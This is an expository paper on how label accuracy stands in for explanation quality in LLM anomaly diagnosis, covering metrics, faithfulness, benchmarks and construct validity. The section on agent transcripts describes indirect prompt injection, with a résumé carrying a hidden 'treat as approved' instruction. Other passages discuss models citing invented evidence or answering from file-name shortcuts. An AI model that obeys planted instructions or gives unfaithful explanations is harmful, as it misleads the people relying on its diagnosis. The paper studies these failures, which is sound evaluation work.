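# Label accuracy as a measure of explanation quality in LLM-based anomaly diagnosis

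## Anomaly diagnosis, explanations and what makes an explanation good

Anomaly diagnosis means working out what kind of abnormality has occurred in a system or a body of data, where it is and why it arose. Anomaly detection only classifies something as normal or abnormal. For a long time, software detected anomalies and people diagnosed them. *TriFleetRCA* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) notes that older programs for analysing computer logs could report that something was wrong but not what had broken. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, now do part of the diagnosis. Because they produce text, they usually return a written explanation along with the diagnosis.

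### What a diagnosis system receives and returns

Much of the research concerns software operations. A large website usually runs as many small programs, called services, which call one another over a network. *RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a ticket-booking system with 64 services for testing. Engineers watch the services through telemetry, the data a running system emits about its own state. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts telemetry into three kinds. Metrics are numbers recorded over time, such as processor load or response time. Logs are the messages each component writes as it runs. Traces follow requests from one component to the next and so show which component depends on which. In *RCAEval*'s sample data, one metric row gives the processor load of a shopping-cart service at a single moment (0.216), and one log row holds the message "GetCart called".

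A failure that starts in one component often spreads. A payment service that relies on a slow database becomes slow itself, and its users complain about payments. Root cause analysis traces such a failure back to the component and fault that started it. Xu and colleagues break a root cause down into the component where the failure began, the time it began and the reason. Their benchmark contains 335 failures with known root causes and more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry. No model can read that much at once, so in their system the model writes Python programs to search the data.

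Other systems use other inputs. *Time-RA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a series of readings, a short description of their source, and a plot. Contextual information can reverse a diagnosis. *A Survey of Reasoning and Agentic Systems in Time Series* (Chang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sudden drop in a series. A model that answers directly from the numbers reports a system failure, while one that checks rival hypotheses against outside records finds that the event is harmless. In factory inspection the input is a photograph of a product, and in video work it is a clip. An AI agent's transcript (its messages, tool calls and their results) can also be diagnosed. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that perform root cause analysis, cites earlier work that examined such transcripts to find out why agents had failed.

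The output has up to four parts: a verdict, a category, a location and a written explanation. The category comes from a fixed list. *ARFBench* (2026), a benchmark built on software incidents, uses a short list: level shift, transient spike, change in seasonality, change in variance, change in trend, or no anomaly. Yang and colleagues distinguish 14 types for single time series and six more for several series considered together. A location may be a stretch of time, a region of a photograph or the name of a service.

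The explanation is free text, and its contents vary. For root cause analysis from logs, the review *LLM4Log* (2026) lists a description of the cause, the component or configuration at fault, and sometimes repair advice with supporting evidence. Patel and colleagues' system returns a root cause, the line numbers of the evidence for it, a step from the repair manual and a confidence level.

### How labels are scored

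The label is the category or component that a benchmark's creators consider correct for a case. Label accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the label. Suppose a test contains ten failures: six network delays, three processor overloads and one memory leak. A model labels all six delays and two of the overloads correctly, but labels the third overload and the leak "network delay". Its accuracy is eight out of ten, or 0.8.

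Some systems return a ranked list of suspects instead of a single answer. Top-k accuracy then counts a case as correct if the true answer is among the first k. If the model above had ranked the true answer second in one of the two cases it got wrong, its top-1 accuracy would be 0.8 and its top-2 accuracy 0.9. Pham and colleagues use a version called AC@k that allows for several true causes. For each case, it divides the number of true causes among the first k suspects by either k or the total number of true causes, whichever is smaller, and then averages the results over all cases.

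Accuracy can be high even when a model does well only on the most common category. Macro-F1 corrects for this by giving every category equal weight. For each category, precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of that label that were correct, recall (R) is the share of true cases that the model found, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

| Category | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network delay | 6/8 | 6/6 | 0.86 |
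| Processor overload | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| Memory leak | no uses | 0/1 | 0 |

Macro-F1 is the unweighted mean of the last column, 0.55, which is well below the accuracy of 0.8. Xu and colleagues use a stricter rule that gives a model one point if every requested element is correct and zero otherwise. None of these formulas scores the text of the explanation.

### Why reference labels are common and reference explanations rare

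Labels are often a by-product of making the data. In fault injection, researchers deliberately break a working system. Pham and colleagues run three test applications normally, then inject a fault into a randomly chosen service and collect the abnormal telemetry, so they know the label before they collect any abnormal data. Image collections for factory inspection likewise come with a verdict, the type of defect and a mask that marks the defective pixels. A computer can check an answer against such a label almost instantly. Xu and colleagues list all possible components and reasons in the prompt so that a correct answer is not marked wrong for its wording.

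Labels still take some work. Three engineers checked whether the telemetry in each record that Xu and colleagues had gathered pointed to the labelled cause, and 77 of the 412 records were excluded.

A reference explanation takes much more work to produce than a reference label. Many different texts can explain one failure well, so no single wording can serve as the correct answer. The person who injects a fault also knows where it started but not how it spread. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *OpenRCA 2.0* that existing datasets give only the root cause and leave out the path from it to the symptom. *Beyond Fault Localization* required researchers to mark such paths by hand. Yang and colleagues saved labour by having several language models write the reference reasons for their dataset of about 40,000 samples, with GPT-4 choosing among them and correcting them. New explanations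 can be compared with these references, but a high score then measures similarity to other models' prose.

Human grading is also hard to scale. In *AnomalyJev*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) obtained more than 1,600 ratings from two experts for 640 explanations of image anomalies. Their automatic checker covered 11,586 explanations, comparing the defect type and location stated in each with the label and the mask.

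### Four qualities of an explanation

A "good" explanation can mean at least four things. Factual correctness is whether the statements in an explanation are true of the data, for example whether the response time rose and whether the quoted log message is in the log. Causal correctness is whether the explanation names the true cause and the route from cause to symptom. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of reasoning failures in root cause analysis of cloud systems, argues for including the route because, when a failure passes through several components, a diagnosis can name the right cause and still describe the spread wrongly.

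An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), the usual reference, separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In its example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge believes the prediction came from reasoning that the program didn't use, and that belief may affect whether the defendant goes free.

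Jacovi and Goldberg derive rules for testing faithfulness from this distinction. People should not grade faithfulness, because a person who could see the model's true reasons would not need the explanation. A test of faithfulness also should not rely on correct answers supplied by people, because a faithful explanation must be able to give the reasons for a wrong prediction too. So whether a label is right does not determine whether its explanation is faithful. They also concede that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because any explanation simplifies, and they ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is.

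An explanation is useful if it helps a person verify the diagnosis, make a decision or carry out a repair. An explanation can be useful without being at all faithful, as an imaginary case from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. A program highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the program reached its answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness (there called utility) as complementary qualities.

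Several papers on anomalies use the word "faithfulness" for something else. Wang and colleagues define it as the correctness of the claims in an explanation, which is factual correctness. *TSQueryBench* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of time series, defines "data faithfulness" in much the same way, and Chang and colleagues write of reasoning that is faithful to the temporal evidence. *Tiny but Trusted* (2026), on anomalies in plotted series, uses "explanation faithfulness" for six volunteers' ratings of how well the plot supported each explanation. Those ratings are informative about factual correctness and plausibility, but Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgements of this kind as tests of faithfulness.

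*Walk the Talk* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) combines two senses of "faithfulness" in one measure for programs that detect anomalies in logs. The first part measures whether the program gives most weight to the log events that caused the anomaly, which is close to causal correctness. The second measures whether the program's confidence falls when the most heavily weighted event is removed, which does concern the program's own reasons. A high "faithfulness" score in this literature may therefore be no evidence of why the model answered as it did.

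### One fault, three explanations

An invented example shows how the four qualities differ. A web shop's pages have become slow. The shop's web service needs two database queries for each page, and the database runs on another machine. Someone testing the system has delayed the network traffic between the two machines, much as Pham and colleagues do with a tool called traffic control. The delay adds 200 milliseconds to every query.

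Pages that took 60 milliseconds now take 460. A query timed at the web service takes 205 milliseconds instead of 5, while the database still records 3 milliseconds of work. Processor load is normal on both machines. The log contains no errors because the web service waits one second before it gives up on a query.

A model that writes its label first and its explanation afterwards might return any of these texts, each under the label "network delay":

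- *Sound:* "Queries take 205 ms when timed at the web service, but the database still finishes its part in 3 ms. The added time arises on the network between them. Each page waits for two queries, so pages are about 400 ms slower."
- *Wrong route:* "Page time has risen from 60 to 460 ms and query time from 5 to 205 ms. The connection between customers and the web service is delaying requests, and the queries are held up behind them."
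- *Invented log line:* "At 14:02:11 the web service logged 'database connection timed out'. The network between the web service and the database is delaying traffic, so each query waits and each page waits for its queries."

| Explanation | Label | Factually correct | Causally correct | Faithful | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | right | yes | yes | text alone cannot show it | yes |
| Wrong route | right | yes | no | text alone cannot show it | no |
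| Invented log line | right | no | yes | no | in part |

The figures in the wrong-route explanation are all in the data, but the inference drawn from them is wrong. An engineer who acts on it checks the customers' connection and finds nothing, while the delay to the database continues. A benchmark that also graded the affected link would catch this mistake, but it would still pass the explanation with the invented log line, because that explanation places the delay on the right link. An engineer who reads that explanation can find the fault but cannot confirm the diagnosis from the evidence given, and may well discard a correct diagnosis after failing to find the line in the log. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, uses the term "phantom evidence" for a similar fault in medical reports, where the text cites a test result that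 the model never received.

Faithfulness is the hardest column to fill in. The invented line is unfaithful because it was not in the input and the model had already written the label, so it cannot have been a reason for the label. If the model had written its reasoning first, the invented line might have led it to the label, and the explanation would then have been faithful but false. The sound explanation could also be unfaithful. Perhaps the model outputs "network delay" whenever pages are slow and processors are idle, without using the comparison of the two timings. If so, it would give the same label when the database was slow, for instance because its disk was failing. The wrong-route explanation may be faithful, since the model may have followed the bad reasoning it describes.

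Label accuracy gives each of the three texts a full point.

On a running system, Patel and colleagues found a milder version of the invented log line problem, in which the model cited real but unhelpful evidence. They blocked all outgoing traffic from a group of services, which could then no longer look up the addresses of other machines, and gave a mid-sized open model evidence from the whole cluster. In all five trials, the model correctly named the blocked traffic as the cause, but it never cited the network rule that blocked it. Instead it cited an error message, a scheduling event and the state of a container, which would send an engineer to the affected services rather than to the rule that needed changing. Patel and colleagues argue that the model can only have got its answer from the rule, which was in its prompt. If they are right, the citations were unfaithful as well as unhelpful,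 though only a trial without the rule in the prompt could settle that. Five trials with one model and one kind of fault cannot show how common the problem is, but they show that it occurs outside invented examples and that scoring only the labels would have counted all five trials as successes.

Wang and colleagues note that evaluations of image anomaly systems often score only the verdict and leave most of the explanation unexamined. When such a score is used to judge explanations, it serves as a proxy, a quantity measured in place of another that is harder to measure. Whether a proxy measures what people take it to measure is a question of construct validity. Does a correct label give good reason to believe that the accompanying explanation is causally correct, faithful or useful? Where it does not, what should an evaluation measure instead?

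## How published evaluations let labels stand for explanations

Some papers describe a system as interpretable, faithful or able to reason and support that description with a label score, though few claim outright that a correct label proves a good explanation. The label score is one measure among several when people or a second model also grade the explanation text, but in other papers it is the main evidence for the claim.

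### Anomaly types as a part of interpretability

In *Large Language Models can Deliver Accurate and Interpretable Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 without further training to find anomalies in time series. They list a written explanation, an anomaly type and an alarm level as aspects of interpretability. They argue that the type helps engineers because a spike suggests a sudden incident, while a lasting shift suggests deterioration. They use eight types, such as "single spike", "multiple dips" and "transient level shift up".

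To score the types, engineers labelled 100 anomalous samples and could give a sample more than one type. A prediction counted as correct if it matched any human label. By this lenient rule, GPT-4 scored between 79% and 93% on three datasets, and its F1, pooled over all types, was between 0.65 and 0.80. Liu and colleagues call this "excellent anomaly classification quality" that assists interpretable detection. Their evidence also includes engineers' ratings of the texts.

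In one of their two showcase examples, the label contradicts the text. The label is "single spike", which they define as one brief, sharp rise, but the text lists five anomalous points: four spikes and a dip. If the reference label were "multiple spikes", label accuracy would penalise the case even though the text was roughly correct. If it were "single spike", the case would earn a full point even though the text lists four anomalies too many.

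Yang and colleagues score the explanations separately from the anomaly types. Four measures compare each explanation with a reference text, and for a fifth, GPT-4 grades the explanation's logical integrity from 1 to 5. Their work therefore does not use labels to stand for explanations, but the two kinds of score can be compared.

They tested six language models before and after fine-tuning (further training on their data), which gives twelve results for single series and twelve for multiple series considered together. Ranking these results by type F1 and by GPT-4's grade produces similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.74 for single series and 0.59 for multiple series (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). But on multiple series, the fine-tuned Phi-4-mini had the highest type F1 (0.44) and only the sixth-highest grade for its texts. The fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B had the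 highest grade, 2.9 out of 5, with a type F1 of 0.29.

GPT-4 also chose and corrected the reference labels, which may have inflated the agreement between the two scores. It graded for logic and invented content, so a coherent account of the wrong cause could score well. The similarity measures are even less informative, because texts about anomalies in the same kind of data resemble one another whether or not the diagnosis is right. On single series, one measure stayed between 0.88 and 0.93 for every model, while type F1 ranged from 0.03 to 0.15.

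### Multiple-choice answers as reasoning

In factory inspection, the usual test of understanding is a set of multiple-choice questions. For *MMAD*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote 39,672 questions about 8,366 product photographs. One kind of question asks whether the product has a defect. Four more ask about the defect's type, location, appearance and likely effect, and two ask about the product itself. They write that the type question verifies "the model's basis for anomaly discrimination" and that the location question verifies it further. On this view, correct follow-up answers are evidence of why the model judged the product defective.

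A model taking the test has to recognise the right option in a list, but never has to write an explanation. Random guessing earns 50% on the yes-or-no question and 25% on each of the other six kinds of question, or 28.6% on average. GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests, averaged 74.9%, and human experts averaged 86.7%.

GPT-4o chose the right effect of a defect in 83% of cases but the right location in only 56%, so it must often have chosen the right effect without correctly locating the defect. General knowledge may be enough to answer many of the effect questions. For example, a crack in a bottle is likely to cause a leak wherever it is.

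An experiment by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAD*, supports this reading. They gave an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same photographs with a box drawn around the true defect. Its accuracy rose by 26 points on location and 8.5 points on type, but fell by about one point on effect. If the model had been working out effects from what it saw of the defect, the box should have improved its accuracy on effect too. The box may also have drawn attention away from the rest of the product, so the result is only suggestive.

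The OmniAD model outputs a coded map of the defective area, then a passage of reasoning, then an answer. It scored 79.9% on the MMAD questions, against 64.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Zhao and colleagues conclude from this result and four tests of defect detection that their approach is a practical route to "accurate and interpretable industrial anomaly reasoning". The detection tests check the map and the MMAD questions check the answer, but neither grades the reasoning. OmniAD scored lower than GPT-4o (67.2% against 73.2%) on the questions about a defect's appearance, which come closest to a written description.

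*RobustMAD* (2026), a later benchmark, criticizes MMAD's restricted format for not reflecting the open-ended questions that arise in real inspections. The format matters for explanations too, because a model answering an open question has to select which evidence to mention.

### Recovering the label from the explanation

Evaluators can also use a label to test the text directly. *LATERN* (Piehl and Ye, 2026) describes a system that finds and explains crimes and accidents in surveillance video. The videos come without reference explanations, so Piehl and Ye evaluate the system's explanations by human preference, length and "descriptiveness", which they acknowledge are proxies.

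Descriptiveness is the share of explanations from which a judge model picks the right category. The judge, a language model that grades another model's output, receives the explanation but no part of the video. It must pick one of 13 categories, including robbery, arson, fighting and road accidents. A program converts synonyms such as "fight" to the official category names and compares the choice with the true category, which it reads from the video's file name.

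Piehl and Ye intend the score to reward "discriminative event details rather than generic anomaly statements". It does penalise generic texts such as "something unusual is happening near the counter", which give the judge little information. But a text that names its category passes trivially, so "This is a robbery" would earn the point without citing any evidence. "A masked man commits a robbery with a gun" would also earn it, even if the video showed neither a mask nor a gun, because the judge cannot check. A careful description of someone slipping goods into a bag might fail, because the list contains four similar categories: shoplifting, stealing, robbery and burglary.

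The system may even favour explanations that name the crime. It splits a video into short segments, explains each one and gives it an anomaly score, which rises when the explanation contains words from a fixed list that includes "robbery", "arson" and "vandalism". It then uses the high-scoring segments to explain the whole event. The published procedure has no step that hides category names from the judge, so the size of this effect is unknown. Masking those names would make the test harder to pass just by naming the crime.

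The table compares the explanation of the whole event with three alternatives built from segment explanations. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Explanation | Category recovered | Preferred by people | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole event | 27.9% | 80.5% | 47 tokens |
| Most anomalous segment | 24.6% | 11.5% | 69 tokens |
| Random segment | 16.3% | 6.0% | 71 tokens |
| All segments joined | 26.4% | 2.0% | 2,410 tokens |

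Random guessing among 13 categories would succeed 7.7% of the time, so every kind of text carried some information about the category. But the whole-event explanation and the joined segments had almost the same label score, even though people strongly preferred the first and almost never chose the second. Joining every segment keeps the clues to the category but makes readers find them among thousands of words. Without the human preferences that Piehl and Ye also report, the two would look almost equally good.

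### Agreement with the true type as faithfulness

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion*, infer the faithfulness of their explanations from a label score. No language model writes these explanations, but the same inference could be made if one did. Their program inspects product photographs for structural anomalies, which are local damage such as scratches, and logical anomalies, which break a rule about the whole product, for example when a bag of screws has one nut too few.

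Five components score each photograph. The program divides each score by a value that 99% of normal photographs stay below, so a result above 1 is unusual. Three components count towards "logical" anomalies and two towards "structural" ones. To explain a detection, the program adds up how far each group's scores exceed 1 and reports the type with the larger total. For logical anomalies it also reports a count, such as zero labels on a bottle that should have two.

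The reported type matched the true type for 73.8% of anomalies on average. Agreement was lowest for boxes of pushpins (52.9%, hardly better than a coin toss) and highest for breakfast boxes (81.5%). Li, Yu and colleagues take the average as evidence that the explanations are "largely faithful to the detector's decisions".

As Jacovi and Goldberg's rules imply, agreement with the true type cannot establish that. The program's own arithmetic shows why. It combines the five calibrated scores, *s*₁ to *s*₅, into one anomaly score:

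*S* = (*s*₁⁶ + *s*₂⁶ + *s*₃⁶ + *s*₄⁶ + *s*₅⁶)^(1/6)

The sixth power lets the largest score dominate. Suppose a part is missing, the three logical components each score 1.3, and the structural components score 1.8 and 0.9. The excesses add up to 0.9 for "logical" and 0.8 for "structural", so the program reports "logical", which is correct. But the structural component that scored 1.8 contributes about 34 of the 49 units inside the brackets, so the explanation misreports what mainly drove the score.

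Suppose only the structural components respond to the missing part. The program reports "structural", which is the wrong type but accurately describes what the program based its decision on. A test of faithfulness would remove each group of components in turn and check whether removing the reported group lowered the anomaly score the most.

### Labels as the whole diagnosis

A diagnosis of an AI agent's transcript can consist entirely of labels. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents models that read a transcript and judge whether the agent did anything unsafe. If so, a model then names the source of the risk (8 categories), the way the agent failed (14) and the resulting harm (10). The paper describes its approach as able to diagnose "the root causes of unsafe actions".

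On a benchmark with 250 unsafe transcripts, a version with four billion parameters named the right source in 82.0% of cases, the right failure in 32.4% and the right harm in 58.4%, so all three labels were right together in at most 32.4% of cases. Even a fully correct set of labels leaves much out. For example, "indirect prompt injection" means that the agent met malicious instructions in outside material, such as a web page, but the label does not identify the page or the sentence, or explain why the agent obeyed. Two models could give the same label while attributing the failure to different steps in the transcript.

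The scores also depend on familiarity with the categories. GPT-5.2 named the right source in only 41.6% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 36.8%. *AgentDoG* attributes the gap between these models and its own to training on the categories, which general models lack. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the four models whose votes helped set the benchmark's labels, with people reviewing disputed cases. Their low agreement with the final labels suggests that the result depends heavily on how the instructions explain the categories. Low accuracy could therefore reflect confusion over the label scheme as well as a failure to understand what went wrong.

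A separate part of the framework comes closer to an explanation. It measures how much each step in a transcript raises the probability of the agent's final action, then repeats the analysis for individual sentences. In one example, an agent that screens job applicants reads a résumé with a hidden instruction to treat the candidate as approved, and the method identifies that instruction. The paper gives accuracy figures for the labels, but for this part it gives three examples. In these examples the probabilities mostly come from an AgentDoG model, so the method shows which text makes the action likely for that model, but the agent that acted may have responded to something else.

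### Labels as training rewards

Researchers also use labels to train models to explain anomalies. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to the same input, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *IAD-R1*, use this method for factory inspection after first training models on about 2,900 examples with written reasoning. They use four rewards because they recognise that rewarding only the final answer cannot separate correct answers with clear reasoning from correct answers with "chaotic reasoning".

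| Reward | What the program checks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | whether "yes" or "no" matches the label | 0 or 1 |
| Location | whether the stated place falls in the right cell of a 3 × 3 grid | 0 or 1 |
| Type | how closely the stated defect type matches the label | 0 to 1 |
| Consistency | whether the response has the required sections | 0 or 1 |

Despite its name, the consistency reward checks only which sections a response contains and does not compare the reasoning with the conclusion. A program matches text patterns to check that a response about a defective product has marked sections for reasoning, location, type and answer, and that a response about a normal product has only reasoning and an answer. A response whose reasoning describes an undamaged surface can therefore receive the full reward if its other sections read "top left", "scratch" and "yes" and those three entries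 match the labels.

The training signal for each response is its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. Two responses in the same group with the same labels and format therefore receive the same signal no matter how much their reasoning differs, so this stage does not directly favour the sounder explanation.

The additional labels improved the models' accuracy. In tests without a reference photograph, rewarding only the answer left three models 3.1 to 7.4 points less accurate than before reinforcement learning, while using all four rewards made them 0.2 to 4.3 points more accurate. These figures measure yes-or-no answers. Li, Cao and colleagues offer example outputs to support their claim that reasoning and answer agree. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, which illustrates the problem but doesn't show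 how often their own models avoid it.

Zhao and colleagues train OmniAD with similar rewards for the format, the defect map and the answer, none of which assesses the content of the reasoning. They explain that automatic rewards avoid expensive annotation of the reasoning. One risk is that optimising a proxy can weaken its link to the quality it stands for.

### The case for scoring labels

Saving human labour is a serious argument in favour of labels. Checking the MMAD questions took 26 people more than 200 hours, but researchers can now test any number of models on them without further human grading. Reinforcement learning requires a score for every response a model writes during training, and there are far more of these than experts could grade.

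Label scoring also gives the same answers the same score every time, so two laboratories can compare results directly. It needs no judge model, whose grades may change with its version or instructions. Labels can even help check explanations, as in Wang and colleagues' automatic checker.

Fine categories strengthen the case because they are harder to guess than a yes-or-no verdict. A random guess is right half the time with two equally likely answers and about 7% of the time with 14. A random guess at all three AgentDoG labels would be right about once in 1,120 attempts. A specific label also implies more about the data. "Transient level shift up" is wrong if the readings never returned to their old level, whereas "anomalous" could still be right.

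But these odds apply only to blind guessing. A model may also reach the right label through a common pattern, a hint in the question or general knowledge of the product, and adding categories does not necessarily prevent this. MMAD's questions about the effects of defects have four options each, yet drawing a box around the defect did not help Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer them.

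## When a correct label is evidence of a good explanation, and when it is not

A model can reach the correct label through guesses, hints or familiar patterns and still give a poor explanation. How much such cases weaken label accuracy as a measure of explanation quality can be partly calculated, and the result differs for causal correctness and faithfulness.

### Accuracy as an upper bound

Let L mean "the label is correct" and G mean "the explanation is good", in any one of the four senses. P(L) is then label accuracy, and P(G) is the share of cases with a good explanation. Each splits into two parts:

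P(L) = P(L and G) + P(L and not G)

P(G) = P(L and G) + P(not L and G)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the part they share:

P(L) − P(G) = P(L and not G) − P(not L and G)

Label accuracy minus the share of good explanations equals the share of cases with a correct label and a bad explanation, minus the share with a wrong label and a good explanation. These two shares can cancel out. If each is 20% of all cases, accuracy equals the share of good explanations, even though the correctness of the label does not match the quality of the explanation in 40% of cases.

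For causal correctness, the last term should be zero, because the true cause and route determine the category, and a model that names them ought to give the right label. Accuracy is then an upper bound on causal correctness, and the gap between them is the rate of unsupported correct diagnoses, which tests with injected faults can measure. If a system has 30% accuracy, at most 30% of its explanations are causally correct, so a low score is also evidence of poor explanations. At 90% accuracy, the share could be anywhere from zero to 90%.

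Label accuracy is an upper limit on the share of causally correct explanations only if each label agrees with its explanation and the reference labels are right. Neither is certain. GPT-4, for example, put the label "single spike" above a list of five anomalies. If either condition fails, a sound explanation can have a label that is counted as wrong, and the limit rises by the share of such cases. If they make up 5% of a test, an accuracy of 70% allows up to 75% of explanations to be causally correct.

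Label accuracy sets no such bound on faithfulness, which measures whether the explanation matches how the model reached its answer. A model that answers "network delay" to every fault, and explains that it always gives this answer, would have zero accuracy on 100 disk faults but perfectly faithful explanations. Another model might read the fault's name in a file name and then write an analysis of processor loads that played no part in its answer. Its accuracy could be 100% and its faithfulness zero. Accuracy doesn't bound usefulness either, because an engineer may see from well-chosen evidence that the label is wrong and use that evidence to find the true fault.

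### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose two systems diagnose the same 100 failures, and "good" means causally correct.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, good explanation | 50 | 65 |
| Right label, bad explanation | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong label, bad explanation | 20 | 30 |
| Label accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Good explanations | 50% | 65% |

System A labels 80 of 100 cases correctly, 10 more than System B, but it gives good explanations for only 50 of them, while System B does so for 65. System A therefore has 30 unsupported diagnoses, meaning correct labels without good explanations, compared with 5 for System B. Those extra unsupported diagnoses account for its entire lead in accuracy.

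Within each system, a right label is still evidence of a good explanation. By Bayes' rule, learning that a label is right multiplies the odds of a good explanation by the share of good explanations with right labels divided by the share of bad explanations with right labels. The first share is 1 here because every good explanation has a right label. In System A, 30 of the 50 bad explanations also have right labels, so the factor is 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and the odds move from 50:50 to 50:30. In System B, only 5 of the 35 bad explanations do, so the factor is 7 and the odds move from 65:35 to 65:5.

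A correct label is strong evidence of a good explanation only when bad explanations rarely come with correct labels. Anything that helps a model reach the correct label without finding the reasons for it weakens that evidence.

### Guessing

Blind guessing is the simplest case. Suppose a model can diagnose a share *k* of the failures and guesses the rest among *m* equally common categories. Its accuracy is

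*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*

If a model correctly diagnoses half the cases and guesses at random among five categories for the rest, its accuracy is 0.5 + 0.1, or 60%. In every 100 cases, 10 of the 60 correct labels are then guesses, or one in six. The model will probably write explanations for those 10 that are as confident as the other 50. The share of correct labels that are guesses would be one in three with two categories and one in 15 with 14 categories.

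Solving the formula for *k* gives an estimate of the share of failures diagnosed, *k* = (*ma* − 1)/(*m* − 1), which is 0.5 in the example. But this correction works only for blind guesses. Suppose the model answers "network delay" whenever it cannot diagnose a failure, and 60% of those failures are network delays. Accuracy is then 80%, three in eight correct labels are guesses, and the formula estimates the share diagnosed at 75% instead of 50%. A shortcut that is right more often would inflate the estimate further.

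### What a label leaves out

Information theory measures the content of a label in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. A label drawn from 14 categories carries at most log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits, and less if some categories are more common than others. With five categories, a label carries 2.3 bits if all are equally common, but 1.8 if one accounts for 60% of cases and the others for 10% each.

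An explanation has to identify how the fault produced the symptom as well as naming the fault. If the fault can reach the symptom by eight equally likely routes, a correct label rules out none of them, and identifying the route takes three more bits of information. Label accuracy is coarser than the label itself, because it counts each case only as right or wrong.

Labels can also be doubtful. *Video-HOCA* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested models on videos of physically impossible events, such as coffee pouring into a cup without the level rising. The benchmark sorts these events into nine categories under two branches. Three categories cover faults in an object itself, such as its shape or persistence, and six cover faulty interactions, such as collisions or shadows. To check the scheme, three annotators relabelled 120 videos from the written rules. Their agreement on the branch was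 substantial, with a kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but their agreement on the nine categories was only moderate. Some of a model's "wrong" labels may therefore be ones a careful person would also have given.

The opposite defect is a true label that the data cannot support. Xu and colleagues excluded records with such labels from their benchmark. If they had kept them, a model could have been marked correct on those records only by giving an unsupported diagnosis.

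The choice of metric also matters. Across the 20 models that Liu, Ye and colleagues tested, average accuracy at naming the category was 34.0% for object faults and 48.8% for interaction faults. Macro-F1 was 36.5 for object faults and 44.3 for interaction faults, which makes the gap about half as large, even though the categories are roughly equal in size. Plain accuracy can mislead much more when one type of fault dominates, as it may in the records of a real service.

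*Video-HOCA* also asks for an open explanation, which a judge model marks from 0 to 100 against a human-verified reference. On 100 sampled answers, the judge's marks correlated at 0.90 with human ones. Some models did far better on these explanations than on the labels:

| Model | Category macro-F1 (object / interaction) | Explanation score (object / interaction) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 21.9 / 1.3 | 75.8 / 61.1 |
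| InternVL-3.5-8B | 40.5 / 49.4 | 53.7 / 47.2 |

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored a macro-F1 of 1.3, far below random guessing, so it probably had trouble with the answer format or the category scheme as well as the physics. GLM-4.6V-106B gained 38 points on interaction categories when it wrote out its reasoning first, but only three points on explanations of the same branch. In this benchmark, the category and the explanation answer separate questions, so they need not agree, and label accuracy is no longer an upper bound on explanation quality.

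### Construct validity

Psychologists met a similar problem in testing personality and intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that a test needs construct validation whenever no available criterion fully defines the quality it is meant to measure. Their example is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough to show that the scores predict sweating, but not that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. The two interpretations predict different results on other measures. If the scores also rise with tenseness as rated by acquaintances, and are unrelated to career aims, the anxiety interpretation becomes more plausible.

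Label accuracy measures how often a system names the right category. Using it to measure reasoning needs more justification, because a system can also reach the right label by guessing, using a shortcut, or drawing on knowledge of the category scheme. Each of these explanations predicts something that the reasoning explanation does not. For example, a system that relies on a shortcut should fail when the relevant cue is removed from the input.

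Cronbach and Meehl also warned against assuming that the criterion is valid. A psychiatrist's rating of a patient's rigidity may be no more valid than the test it is supposed to check. Expert marks for explanations call for the same caution, because experts can reward fluent prose. If label accuracy and expert marks agree poorly, at least one of them is a poor measure of explanation quality, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

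*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. The same benchmark can therefore support a claim about categories without supporting one about explanations. Messick distinguished two threats to validity. The first is that a test may leave out important parts of the quality being measured, as label scoring leaves out the causal route. The second is that scores may reflect something irrelevant to that quality. Extraneous clues can raise scores, as general knowledge seems to do on MMAD's questions about the effects of defects, and irrelevant demands can lower them, as AgentDoG's unfamiliar categories may have done for GPT-5.2.

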